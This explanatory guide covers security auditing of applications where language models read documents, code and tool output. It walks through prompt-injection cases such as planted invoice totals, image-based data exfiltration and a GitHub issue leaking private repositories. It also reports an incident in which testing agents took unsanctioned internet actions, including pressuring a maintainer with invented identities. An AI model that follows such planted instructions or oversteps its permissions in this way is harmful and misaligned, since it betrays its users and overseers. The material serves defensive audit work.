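# Security audits of applications that let a language model read documents, read code repositories and call tools

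## What such an audit examines, and why an ordinary penetration test misses part of it

Many products now use a large language model (LLM), a program that continues a text one fragment at a time, to summarise documents, read code repositories or operate other software. An LLM feature is the part of a product where the model reads text and answers or acts, including the code, permissions and tools around it. A security audit of an LLM feature investigates what an outsider can make it do by writing text that the model will later read. The outsider need not log in or break anything, since it may be enough to put the text in a supplier's invoice, a comment in a code file or the response of a connected tool.

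The audit covers the model, which the audited firm often rents from another company, and the surrounding code, which tests of the model alone do not reach. *AgentLens* (2026), a paper proposing a framework for such audits, explains that security also depends on how that code interprets the model's response and turns it into tool calls, external requests and other actions.

### From the system prompt to the screen

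Suppose a firm gives its accounts department an assistant that summarises incoming invoices, looks up suppliers in a database and sends email. The developer has written a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that tell the model what its job is and what to avoid. When an employee types a request such as "summarise this invoice", the application fetches the invoice, which counts as outside content because someone outside the firm wrote it. Each text has a trust level, which is the authority the application gives it according to whether it is an operator instruction, a user request or outside content. The application joins all three texts into one prompt and sends it to the model.

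The model's output is text, and part of it may be a tool call, a structured line that names a function and its arguments, such as an email address and a message. Ordinary code outside the model reads this line and runs the function. cirosec's *Penetration Testing LLM Web Apps* (2026), a security firm's account of its recent engagements, notes that this code often uses one generic credential with far wider access than the employee has. The function's result goes back into the prompt as more outside content. An agent is a model that runs in such a loop, choosing and calling tools until it finishes the task.

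The last step, displaying the answer on the user's screen, is easy to overlook. Chat windows usually turn the model's text into a formatted page, including images. In one of cirosec's engagements, the browser's security rules allowed images from a domain that an attacker could control. Planted text led the model to add an image whose address contained customers' email addresses, and when the browser tried to load the image, it sent them to the attacker's server. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar command-line attack that needed no tool call. A malicious spreadsheet cell led the model to print a control sequence, and the Terminal program on a Mac responded with a network lookup that carried data from other rows.

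### One channel for instructions and data

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions the developer or user did not intend. The programmer Simon Willison named it after SQL injection, an older flaw in websites (Willison, 2025, *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*). A site that looks up a customer by name sends its database a query written in SQL. If the code pastes the visitor's input straight into the query, the visitor can type SQL instead of a name, and the database runs it.

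Programmers can prevent SQL injection with a parameterised query, which sends the database a command containing a placeholder and supplies the visitor's input separately as the placeholder's value. The database engine never treats that value as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C warns security staff not to expect an equivalent fix for prompt injection. A language model receives instructions and outside content as one sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words) and predicts the next token. If a recruiter's system asks a model to score a CV, and the CV contains hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate, both instructions are in the same sequence. Developers can mark off the outside content, train the model to give the operator's text priority, or run a detector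 over the input. These measures make an attack less likely to succeed, but David C describes them as attempts to overlay a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not contain it.

A second difficulty, which better prompt engineering would not remove, is that the same sentence can be data or a command depending on the user's task. Chang and colleagues give the example of a document containing the sentence "Send the completed report to the address below." This is material to report if the user asked for a summary, but a legitimate command if the user asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions. A value in a database query never needs to change roles in this way. Authority can matter as much as the task. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of hiring systems, points out that an instruction to waive a mandatory qualification is an attack when it comes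 from an ordinary evaluator but a valid exception when it comes from an authenticated administrator. A filter that sees only the sentence cannot determine whether it is a legitimate instruction.

Newer models resist prompt injection much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. Willison (2026) relays a test that Anthropic commissioned for its coding agent, Claude Code, in which none of 720 attempts succeeded against three of Anthropic's models. Both posts date from the summer of 2026. By the end of that August, Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, had described an attack by the independent researcher Johann Rehberger that gets through the same defence about 80 percent of the time. The commissioned test used a prepared set of 72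 scenarios, whereas Rehberger was free to look for another one, as a real attacker would be. The gap between prompt injection and SQL injection has therefore narrowed in how often attacks work, but developers still cannot guarantee protection against prompt injection as they can against SQL injection.

### Direct and indirect injection

In a direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who types hostile text into the product's input box. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker places the text in material the model reads for its task, such as a document, a code file or tool output. The user is usually the victim in this case and may see nothing unusual. Willison distinguishes both from jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into producing something its maker forbids. He observes that developers who confuse the terms tend to dismiss prompt injection as an embarrassment for the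 model vendor and ignore it in their own products.

The products attacked in the early studies have since changed a great deal, but those studies shaped how the field frames the problem. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. They hid instructions in the invisible comments of a web page and opened the page beside Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read it. In different trials, the chatbot followed the instructions to coax the user into revealing a real name, promote a phishing link and give wrong summaries of search results. Text that the chat window would have blocked got through when it came from the page. In a mock email application built on GPT-4, a planted message made the model forward that message to everyone in the address book. They also attacked the code-completion tool GitHub Copilot through a comment in an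 imported package, which worked in small examples but was much less effective in larger programs.

A few months later, in *Prompt Injection attack against LLM-integrated Applications*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) tried the attack phrases then in circulation on ten commercial applications and had partial success on only two. Some applications treated the input as material to analyse rather than a question to answer. Others demanded a fixed format, or worked through several steps and timed out. The researchers then built HouYi, a method that infers what an application does, writes an attack to suit it and revises the attack after each response. Of 36 applications, 31 were susceptible, and ten vendors confirmed the findings. The study excluded poisoned outside content, so this figure covers only direct injection, where the attacker is the user. The contrast between the two rounds is probably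 the most useful result for an auditor, because a list of stock phrases had made most of the ten products look safe.

A defence that stops direct prompt injection can still fail against indirect injection. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) tried to make a test application fetch internal network addresses that outsiders should not reach, in five scenarios and with seven models. A stricter system prompt, which listed the permitted addresses and told the model to refuse others, stopped every direct attack, but in some cases it failed when the hostile instruction was inside data returned by a tool.

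### The lethal trifecta, and the harms outside it

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a quick test for the risk of data theft. It checks whether an agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. An agent with all three can read a stranger's instruction, collect confidential data and send it to the stranger. A single tool can provide all three properties, as GitHub's official connector for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside tools and data, once did. An attacker could file an issue in a public repository. An agent that read the issue could also open the user's private repositories and publish what it found there in a public pull request (a proposed change to the code).

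The test is useful because removing any one property blocks the theft, whatever the model does. Willison thinks the route for sending data out is generally the easiest to close, and most vendors closed it after researchers broke their products. But data can leave by many routes, including a web request, an image that the browser loads or a link that the user clicks.

A feature can fail badly without the trifecta, because much of the possible damage involves no theft. Chang and colleagues use the term "content-only manipulation" for attacks that change the content of an answer or of what a tool receives, but not the sequence of actions. In their example, an invoice for $500 contains an instruction to report a total of $50. The assistant produces a summary, as the employee asked, and no data leaves the firm, so checking which tools the model called would reveal nothing wrong. The approved CV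 is another example, as is a code review that passes a dangerous change because a comment in the code contains an instruction to approve it. Attacks can also trigger harmful actions that send no secret anywhere, such as paying an invoice when the user wanted only a summary, or saving a false rule in the assistant's memory for later sessions.

OpenAI makes the same distinction when it describes Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that limits outbound requests. According to the help page that Willison quotes, the setting is meant to stop the last stage of data theft, but an injection in an uploaded file could still affect the accuracy of a response. A feature whose whole purpose is to give a verdict would therefore still face its main risk, which is that an injection makes the verdict wrong.

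### Where the ordinary penetration test stops

In a penetration test, hired testers try to break into a system and document how far they get. The evidence of success is normally unauthorised access, higher privileges, exposed data or control of a machine. Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf (2026), in *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*, describe a failure that produces none of this evidence. A security team uses an assistant that summarises alerts and recommends a severity rating for each. An attacker plants instructions in material that the assistant later retrieves, and the assistant downgrades a serious incident, which then never reaches a human analyst. A tester who looks only for a break-in would report no problem, because the attacker stole no password and exploited no server.

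Allahbakhsh and colleagues therefore propose a wider criterion, under which penetration also occurs when an attacker can feasibly induce behaviour that defeats a purpose the system is meant to serve, in this case the accurate sorting of incidents. Under this criterion, a model that misjudges an alert on its own has made an error, which becomes a security finding only if there is a stated threat model, a feasible path for the attacker, behaviour that testers can observe and an objective which that behaviour violates. The buyer therefore has to state the feature's objectives before anyone can test them.

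An ordinary penetration test is still necessary because LLM features run on ordinary servers and web pages, but testers can misjudge what they find there. They would usually give a low rating to a loose rule about where a page may load images from, yet in cirosec's engagement that rule allowed customer data to leak.

### Four assessments that buyers confuse

Security firms may offer any of the following as an "AI security audit". The last column shows how each applies to the invoice assistant.

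| Assessment | What it asks | What the firm would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure assessment | Which untrusted text can reach the model, what private data can the model reach, and what can it do or send? | Anyone can submit an invoice, the credential opens every supplier's record, and email can go to any address |
| Penetration test of the application | Can a tester turn a weakness into harm under stated conditions? | A doctored invoice did, or did not, produce an email to an outsider, in so many attempts |
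| Red-teaming of the model | How does the model itself respond to hostile requests and text? | How the rented model behaves in general, with nothing about this database or these permissions |
| Compliance audit | Does the firm meet the requirements of a named standard or law? | Which required controls and records exist |

An exposure assessment lists exposure paths, the routes by which text an attacker can write could pass through the model and cause harm. Tools can help find the less obvious paths. *PI-Hunter* (2026), for example, generates test cases for each source an agent reads and tracks how an injection spreads through the agent's later steps. The assessment does not prove that any path works, so an audit of an LLM feature also needs a penetration test to try the paths.

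According to cirosec, red-teaming the underlying model requires entirely different methods and expertise from testing an application that calls it. The distinction matters most when a salesperson answers a question about the product with the model's score. Opus 5's result in 129 browser scenarios is encouraging for a firm that uses Opus 5, but it doesn't show whether the firm's email tool restricts recipients. Allahbakhsh and colleagues also contrast penetration tests, in which a tester tries to get past a control, with compliance audits that work purely from a checklist and may record that the control exists.

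### Who answers for what

The model's supplier controls how readily the model follows instructions planted in the text it reads. The firm that builds the feature chooses the documents, tools and credentials, and how answers appear on screen. Contracts or statutes may divide legal liability differently.

Some suppliers are taking on more of the work of checking an agent's actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes an automated check that reviews the agent's actions so that the user doesn't have to approve each one. Willison reports the comparison behind the change. Of 1,053 paid testers, 13.6 percent refused a dangerous command slipped into their session, while the automated check would have blocked 89 percent of such commands. Leaving this review to the supplier looks sensible on those numbers, though the check would still have missed 11 percent of the dangerous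 commands, which is a lot.

Other responses from suppliers leave the work to the customer. Researchers at Zenity Labs showed that a planted support ticket could lead the code editor Cursor to leak access tokens if a developer had connected the editor to a ticketing system. Cursor called this a known issue and advised users to review each MCP server (the program that offers tools through the protocol) and use only those that access trusted content. Willison doubts that this is practical, given how many ways a stranger's text can get in. Google listed data theft by prompt injection in its Antigravity editor as a known issue, ineligible for a reward, while it worked on a fix.

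When a firm connects a model to its own data, the mistake may be in the firm's configuration rather than in the model. Salesforce's Agentforce loaded images only from approved domains, but one domain on the list had expired. Researchers registered that domain and used it to receive customer data. The model's supplier could not have fixed the list. Salesforce fixed it and also restricted the links its agent could produce.

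David C holds the system's owners responsible for the remaining risk, and adds that a system which cannot tolerate it may be a poor use for a language model. *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, 2024), from the security firm NCC Group, gives an older design rule, which is to treat the model as a potential attacker and deny it anything an attacker should not have. Under that rule, the invoice assistant would get only a database credential that the firm could safely give to anyone able to send it an invoice.

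## Agreeing the scope, the access and the rules

Before testers attack an LLM feature, they and the firm agree in writing what the test covers, which attackers it imitates and whose systems it may touch. These choices limit what even skilled testers can find. *AI Red-Teaming Design*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, compares AI testing to testing a bank's security. Lockpicks help testers check the building, but may make employees suspicious if the job is to fool them. If testers bring the wrong tools, they can leave a weakness untested and the bank wrongly confident that it is safe.

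### The feature, the attackers and the harms

The agreement has to name the version of the application to be tested. "The invoice assistant" could mean the version employees use today, next month's release, or a demonstration copy with half its tools switched off. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a nonprofit that publishes much of the free guidance in this field. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* recommends using the same model versions, prompts, tools, permissions and configuration as the live product. It also recommends sending attacks through the application, because attacks sent straight to the model bypass the product's filters. A separate copy with identical settings and invented data usually meets both recommendations without putting real customers at risk.

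The next decision is which attackers to imitate. A stranger who sends a file controls one document and normally doesn't see what the model does with it. The stranger therefore can't easily improve a failed attempt, unless they can buy the same product and practise on it. An outside contributor can write in places the feature routinely reads, such as a public issue or a proposed code change, and can often see the agent's reply and try again.

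A tool supplier has more control than either. The supplier writes the tool description, which tells the model what the tool does, and every answer the tool returns. It also receives whatever the agent sends to the tool and may be able to change the tool after the firm has approved it. A firm that leaves this attacker out of scope is trusting every company whose tools it connects, and anyone who later breaks into one of them.

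A malicious user has an account, types directly to the model and reads each response. This attacker usually wants something the account should not give access to, such as another customer's records. OWASP AI Exchange advises testers to assume that attackers know the current attack techniques, so an attack is likely whenever someone can type into the feature directly. The likelihood of indirect prompt injection depends on whether the attacker can get malicious text into content the model reads without being noticed. The agreement should require testers to plant their text through a route the attacker could use, such as an upload to a shared drive or a comment on a support ticket, because pasting it into the prompt would skip the step that determines how likely the attack is.

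Then the firm says which harms count. "The assistant must be secure" gives a tester nothing to check, whereas these statements do:

- A supplier's bank details reach an address outside the firm.
- The assistant reports a total that differs from the invoice.
- The assistant sends an email when the employee asked only for a summary.

The same output can be harmless in one product and serious in another. OWASP AI Exchange gives the example of a user who persuades a car dealership's chatbot to quote a price, where the severity depends partly on whether the quote legally binds the dealer. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*, from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists setting thresholds as a step before testing begins. This order is sensible because a firm that has already seen its results will be tempted to choose thresholds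 that it passes.

The last thing to agree is what the audit will exclude. The firm may exclude risks it has accepted, or leave the rented model's general behaviour to its supplier. OWASP AI Exchange suggests setting aside attacks that test accepted risks, but keeping them for use if the firm's tolerance changes. It also says the report should name every category that nobody tested, and counts each such gap as a finding. Some exclusions defeat the purpose of the audit. For example, if the firm excludes the email system because another department owns it, the testers cannot show whether the invoice assistant leaks data by email.

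### What the testers may see

Testers have no inside knowledge of the application in a black-box test, some in a grey-box test, and access to source code, prompts and logs in a white-box test. The choice affects the price. It also affects the kinds of flaws testers find, more than buyers tend to expect.

| Access | Tends to find | Tends to miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inside knowledge | Attacks that an outsider can discover and carry out against the live defences | Inputs the testers never notice, and failures with no visible effect | Testers' time spent guessing how the feature works |
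| Partial knowledge: a list of inputs and tools, and accounts with different roles | Leaks between users, and attacks through less obvious inputs | The cause of a failure, and missing checks in the code | Some staff time, and disclosure of the design |
| Source code, prompts and logs | Missing permission checks, credentials with too much access, and attacks that nearly worked | Whether an outsider could find the same route unaided | More staff time, confidentiality terms, and days of reading code |

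Black-box testing is less realistic than it sounds. Testers lack the source code, as attackers do, but they must learn in two weeks what an attacker may have months to work out. Automated methods such as HouYi can help testers make up for the shorter time, but they use up attempts in the process. If the buyer withholds the system prompt, testers will use some of their paid time to rediscover it.

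Some of the most informative tests require inside access. OWASP AI Exchange recommends bypassing the model and sending forged tool calls to the code that checks permissions. If that code accepts a payment request that the user had no right to make, the payment was being prevented only because the model did not request it. Another test covers retrieval, in which the application searches a document store and adds relevant passages to the prompt. Testers query the store directly with different users' credentials. If it returns passages that a user may not read, OWASP AI Exchange counts a failure even when the model leaves them out of its answer, because the data has already crossed the access boundary.

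Logs also let auditors distinguish two results that look identical from outside. Suppose an auditor plants an instruction to send an email, and no email is sent. The model may have ignored the instruction, or it may have tried to send the email and a rule on recipients blocked it. In the second case, the firm depends entirely on that rule and should know it. White-box access followed by a demonstration from the attacker's position is probably the best value for a feature that holds private data or can take actions. For a public chatbot with no tools and no private data, black-box testing may be enough.

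### Recording the tested configuration

A finding is of little use if nobody can reproduce it, and an LLM feature can change while its source code stays the same. Many suppliers let developers call a model by a general name that later points to a newer version. The testers should therefore record the following at the start and check it again at the end:

- the exact model version, its supplier, its settings and the dates of the test
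- the full system prompt, and the template that inserts documents into it
- every tool, with its version and the complete text of its description
- the permissions behind each tool, including which records its credential opens and which network addresses it can reach
- the approval settings, meaning which actions run without a person's consent and what checks them instead
- the filters and detectors in use, with their thresholds
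- the documents in the store and anything the assistant remembers from earlier sessions

Approval settings are easy to forget. When Anthropic made automated checking the default in Claude Code, a firm that relied on the default could have had its earlier test results go out of date, even though it had changed nothing itself.

The model may answer differently when a test is repeated, even if the record is complete. OWASP AI Exchange recommends reporting the reproduction steps and the observed success rate, measured over a sensible number of trials. It also recommends confirming that each control works in ordinary use before attacking it. Otherwise, a tester might misdescribe the fault by reporting that an attack "bypassed" an approval screen that never appeared for anyone.

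### Keeping the test from causing harm

Testers need their own accounts, set up with invented data. For the invoice assistant, they might use an employee account, two fictitious suppliers and a mailbox outside the firm. They need at least two suppliers to show that data passed from one to another.

A canary is a harmless marked string planted in test data. If it appears elsewhere, data has moved. Each record should have its own canary, such as an invented bank reference. If the assistant reads supplier A's invoice and the reference from supplier B's record then arrives in the outside mailbox, the testers know what leaked and where it went. OWASP AI Exchange notes that checking for effects downstream of the model, such as a sent message or a changed record, is typically more effective than scanning the model's output. A simple search for a canary can miss data that the model has translated,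 encoded or summarised. Canaries also don't detect false verdicts, so the testers need invoices with a known correct total to check for those.

The test needs limits on traffic and spending because one attempt can set off a long chain of model calls. Fifty attacks, each tried 20 times at an average of 40 cents per attempt, would cost $400, but an attack that traps the agent in a loop could push one attempt far above that average. A cap on each attempt and on the whole test prevents this. The test also needs its own allowance with the model's supplier, so that it cannot use up the live product's allowance.

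The agreement should list the events that will stop testing, such as real personal data appearing in a result, a test message reaching someone outside the exercise, the live service slowing down, or signs of a genuine intruder. Somebody at the firm must have the authority to halt the test and be reachable while it runs. After a halt, the testers keep the logs, revoke the test credentials and tell the firm what happened.

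Many testers now use their own agents to search for weaknesses, and these agents can cause damage. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 122 attempts at a hacking exercise, according to its *Incident Report*. In the most serious case, an agent invented identities to pressure the maintainer of a real open-source project into accepting malicious code. The institute had allowed open internet access on the system the agent used and had no monitoring built to watch the exercise live.

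An automated tester should therefore run in an isolated environment that can reach only the listed test systems. The network has to enforce that list, because the agent may not follow an instruction in its prompt. A person or a separate program should watch the run and be able to stop it.

A hostile document left in a shared store after the test could also steer a real employee's assistant weeks later. Deleting the original may not be enough, so the clean-up should include a check listed by OWASP AI Exchange, which confirms that the document has also been removed from the search index and any caches. The clean-up should also cover anything the assistant has saved to memory.

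### Whose permission the firm needs

A firm can authorise attacks only on systems it owns, and most LLM features also depend on a model, tools and servers that belong to others.

Model suppliers' rules are stricter than many buyers would guess, and they leave unclear whether ordinary prompt-injection tests need the supplier's permission. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, as it stood in late November 2026, allows security testing of systems that the user owns or has the owner's authorisation to test, but this permission is in the section on breaking into computers and networks. A separate section, on abuse of Anthropic's platform, forbids bypassing guardrails in its products by jailbreaking or prompt injection without Anthropic's prior authorisation. An invoice that tricks the assistant into reporting a wrong total bypasses the customer's instructions, but arguably not Anthropic's guardrails. Relying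 on that argument would be risky, and a tester could remove the risk by emailing Anthropic first.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards" without defining either phrase. It is therefore unclear whether a test counts as solicited when the firm being audited has requested it but OpenAI has not. OpenAI may grant exceptions case by case, and each applies only to the approved partner, use and conditions, so a firm that changes testers partway through an audit should ask OpenAI again.

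Resellers add their own conditions. OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models through one service, requires prior approval for any prompt injection test. It asks applicants to describe the work, the models and providers, the techniques and the timeline (*Red Teaming*). Approval generally takes five business days, and OpenRouter may refuse. It may ban the whole account for testing without approval, which would take the live product offline if the product uses the same account. A separate account avoids that danger, but the firm should declare it to the supplier, because Anthropic forbids creating multiple accounts to avoid detection.

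Suppliers also run access schemes for security professionals, which buyers can mistake for the permission they need. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards* describes a Cyber Verification Program with a tier for authorised penetration testing and red-teaming. This program and OpenAI's similar scheme, Daybreak, relax the safeguards on a model that testers use as an assistant. Anthropic states that its Usage Policy still applies in full to participants. OpenAI tells customers not to enable Daybreak for customer-facing applications, so the audited feature should stay on ordinary access. Otherwise the testers would be attacking a model with different safeguards from the one customers use.

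Testers can avoid most of the trouble with outside tools by connecting the agent to their own server, which imitates the supplier's tool and returns hostile answers. This shows how the agent would behave if the supplier turned malicious, without touching the supplier's systems. To attack the real server, testers need the supplier's authorisation or a published bug bounty programme that covers it. Hosting companies also have their own rules on penetration tests, which the firm should check before approving any test that could flood a shared service.

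Employees may also need to be told about the audit. OWASP AI Exchange suggests testing whether urgent wording or a stream of approval requests leads people to approve actions they would normally refuse. If the audit includes this test, management should agree beforehand how the report will treat individuals who approved such actions.

### What a named checklist settles

Contracts often name a standard in place of part of this negotiation. This helps both sides use the same terms, but all the common standards leave important decisions open.

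OWASP's *AI Testing Guide* (2025) comes closest to a test plan. It has 32 numbered tests: 14 for the application, seven for the model, six for infrastructure and five for data. A contract for the invoice assistant might name AITG-APP-02 (indirect prompt injection), AITG-APP-06 (limits on agent behaviour), AITG-INF-03 (plugin boundary violations) and AITG-DAT-02 (data leaving while the system runs). A contract that names the whole guide also includes tests for bias, toxic output and explainability, because OWASP intended the guide to cover trustworthiness as well as security. Those tests may be worth having, but they leave fewer days for testing the exposure paths. A test number identifies only the subject of a test, so the parties still have to choose the attacker, the route, the number of attempts and the result that counts as a failure.

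The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications is better known and less specific. It ranks categories of risk, and for its 2026 edition the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) checked experts' opinions against thousands of real incidents. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists prompt injection first, followed by sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency, which means giving the model more power to act than it should have. Improper output handling fell from fifth in the 2025 edition to tenth, so a contract that cites an item by number needs to give the year.

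The ranking describes applications in general and may fit a particular feature badly. For example, the image leak that cirosec found was a failure of output handling, the category now ranked last. The ranking also provides no test procedure. Jannawar observes in *AI Security Compliance and Testing Framework for Large Language Model Systems*, a University of Washington thesis, that no unified automated pipeline turns the categories into repeatable test cases.

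OWASP has a Top 10 for agentic applications, separate from its LLM list. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises the first entry, agent goal hijack (ASI01), as malicious content changing what the agent is trying to do. The agentic list suits a feature that calls tools better than the LLM list does, but the two overlap. An invoice that makes the assistant email out a supplier's records could count as prompt injection, information disclosure and excessive agency on the LLM list, and as goal hijack on the agentic list. If a report counts findings by category, the same flaw may appear four times.

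ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) is a formal European standard from a telecommunications standards body. Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI* describes the earlier specification of the same name, whose 13 core principles expand into 72 trackable ones, from secure design to the end of a system's life. A buyer can use such a baseline to ask whether a supplier manages security properly over the years, but as with any compliance audit, the firm still needs a penetration test.

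OWASP also publishes the AI Security Verification Standard and locks the text of each version on release, so a contract that names version 1.0 will still refer to the same requirements two years later. Whichever document the parties choose, they should cite the version and attach their own list of attackers, harms and exclusions.

### Choosing the testers

Testing firms' own web pages show what the firms offer, but are weak evidence of how well they do it. NVISO's *Why the pentesting playbook doesn’t fit* (2026) argues that test suites built for deterministic software, where the same input always gives the same output, fail when applied to AI. NeuralTrust (2026), a security vendor that contributed to OWASP's draft *GenAI Red Teaming Manual*, describes an engagement in eight phases. Three come before the first attack: planning, gathering information about the target, and mapping the points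 where an outsider can reach or influence it. After the attacks, the testers check whether a compromise lasts beyond one session, measure the damage, report, and turn successful attacks into regression tests, which the firm reruns after later changes.

A buyer's main problem is telling whether a vendor can test a real system or only runs a packaged set of jailbreak prompts. Many buyers struggle with this, according to Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder*. The difference matters because tailored attacks succeed far more often than stock phrases, as Liu and colleagues found. The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0* lists signs of good and bad practice, for both simple chatbots and agents that call tools, to help buyers spot "jailbreak-only" offerings.

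OWASP AI Exchange says a team needs expertise in machine learning and offensive security. For features that search documents, it also calls for knowledge of search engineering, because many failures there come from broken access rules or unsafe file parsers and have little to do with the model. A buyer can check for this expertise by asking the people who will do the work, not the salesperson, to explain a past finding caused by the code around the model.

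The firm should also ask whether the testers are independent. A tester that sells filters earns more when it recommends one, even where a narrower database credential would solve the problem for free. NeuralTrust, for example, also sells runtime protection for AI systems, and one of its own attack techniques appears in the manual's appendix. This is not improper, and a company that builds defences may know a lot about attacks, but the contract should require testers to disclose what else they sell. It should also prevent the team that built the feature from choosing the attacks, and let the testers report anything the firm refused to let them try.

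## Mapping what the model reads, reaches and can do

Testers do an exposure assessment before they attack the application, because they can try only the routes they know about. They list separately what the model reads, what it can reach, which decisions depend on it and how information can leave, then join the entries into exposure paths.

Suppose a software company gives its developers a browser-based assistant that summarises documents and reviews code that outsiders propose for its open-source project. The assistant can read internal documents, a private code repository and the build credentials, which are the keys for publishing new versions of the company's software. It can also comment on public issues (questions and bug reports about a project), fetch web pages and show images in its answers.

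### Drawing the trust zones

Testers start with a diagram of how data moves between the parts of the system. The security firm Trail of Bits (2025) uses one in its threat-modelling method, TRAIL. Its staff identify the components with the client, then draw a trust boundary wherever a security control checks, or should check, a connection between two of them, so the diagram also shows where controls are missing. Components that share boundaries form a trust zone.

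Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* maps a web browser with a built-in assistant. The two main zones on the map were the user's machine, which held cookies and browsing data, and the servers of Perplexity, the browser's maker, which ran the chat and agent sessions. The assistant's tools for fetching pages, controlling the browser and searching its history carried data between the zones. The testers used these connections to find attacks that stole a user's emails.

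The map of the software company's assistant needs about four zones: the public internet, the servers of the model and tool suppliers, the developer's browser, and the company's internal systems. Issues enter the prompt from the public internet, and comments go back out to it. Wherever data crosses from one zone to another, the tester records which control checks it, or "none" if there isn't one.

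The tester has to trace each text back to whoever wrote it, because where it is stored can be misleading. A customer's PDF still comes from outside the organization, even after a developer saves it in the internal document store.

### Listing every text the model receives

The tester records who can write each input and what trust level the application assigns to it. The assistant has six inputs besides the system prompt, which only the company can change.

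| Input | Who can write it | Trust level the application gives it |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | The company's developers | User request |
| Uploaded PDFs | Customers, suppliers or anyone else who sends a file | User request, because the application pastes the text into the developer's message |
| Issue text | Anyone with an account on the code-hosting site | Outside content |
| Files on an unmerged branch (a proposed change that nobody has accepted yet) | Anyone who proposes a change | Outside content, except for agent instruction files |
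| Tool descriptions | The tool's supplier | Operator instruction |
| Tool results | The supplier, and anyone whose text the tool returns | Outside content |

An agent instruction file, such as AGENTS.md, sits in a repository and is loaded by a coding agent as guidance from the project's owner. If the assistant loads one from an unmerged branch, it gives a stranger's text the same authority as the owner's. The assistant similarly trusts the PDFs and tool descriptions more than their authors warrant, and the tester should mark all three.

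According to *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), research papers generally treat the system prompt and the user's prompt as trusted and tool results as untrusted. Most also trust the documents that an application retrieves. An auditor should not make that last assumption, since a document store can contain a stranger's PDF. Chat messages can also be untrustworthy, because developers may paste in text from untrusted sources.

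*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) provides a useful checklist for coding agents that includes AGENTS.md, skill files (prompt templates stored in the project), source code comments, and command output, which a tampered test program could control. Short fields are easy to overlook. cirosec mentions a malicious profile name as a way to plant instructions, and nccdavid describes how an attacker's username could enter another user's prompt through a friends list.

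Text can also reach the model long after the attacker wrote it. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) points out that an agent may rewrite or summarise untrusted text, then reuse it in a later step or session. If an assistant saves memories or summaries, the tester should list them as inputs and name the author of the original text as a possible source of their content. The software company's assistant has no memory, so its list stays at six inputs.

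### Finding the inputs that the documentation omits

In its 2026 guidance on threat modelling, Microsoft tells teams to map the system as it actually operates, because design documents simplify it. Testers can find where the documents and the system differ by checking source code, network traffic and logs.

The tester finds each place in the source code where the application calls the model and traces every part of the prompt to its origin. The whole prompt may not be in one file. *Arbiter* (2026) explains that Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, assembles its system prompt at runtime and uses settings called feature flags to choose which sections to include. An auditor who reads the repository therefore also needs to know how those flags are set in the version under test.

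Tracing data forward from the model is harder. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* that CodeQL and Semgrep, two established tools for following data through code, cannot follow it through a model call. Assuming that every input affects the output produces many false alarms, because a model may copy an input, summarise it, reduce it to a single score or ignore it. Their method classifies what happened to each input. It scored 81.7 percent on a measure that penalises both missed flows and false alarms, against 47.5 percent for assuming that every input affects the output. But they developed the classification on plausible, everyday values, and a model that normally ignores a field may still follow an instruction planted there. For a feature with only a few inputs, it is safer at this stage to assume that each one can influence every output.

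Network traffic shows what the application sends. GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections*, a security assessment of its coding assistant with tests from May 2025, calls monitoring this traffic the best way to see what enters the prompt. The tester routes the traffic through a proxy, which records each message and passes it on. When a user asked about one issue, the editor added relevant project files, details about the user and the definitions of all available tools to the prompt.

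Paixão, Tavares and colleagues (2026) did this on a large scale in *Hidden in Plain Sight*. They ran 1,886 releases of five coding agents and captured the first request each sent to its main model. In the latest releases, the requests were between 29,000 and 125,000 characters long, and the user's prompt made up less than 0.1 percent of each, partly because the test prompt was only 21 characters. Tool definitions filled 77 percent of Claude Code's request, and the description of a single tool was longer than all its other instructions together. An auditor who reads only the system prompt would miss most of such a request.

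The role labels on messages in a request, such as "user" or "assistant", can also be misleading. Paixão and colleagues found that Gemini CLI and Qwen Code put some of their own text in messages with the user role, so a tester has to establish who wrote the text without relying on its label. Paixão and colleagues started each agent in an empty folder and kept only its first request, so their captures contain no repository files or tool results. An audit needs to record a whole task, with a realistic repository and working tools.

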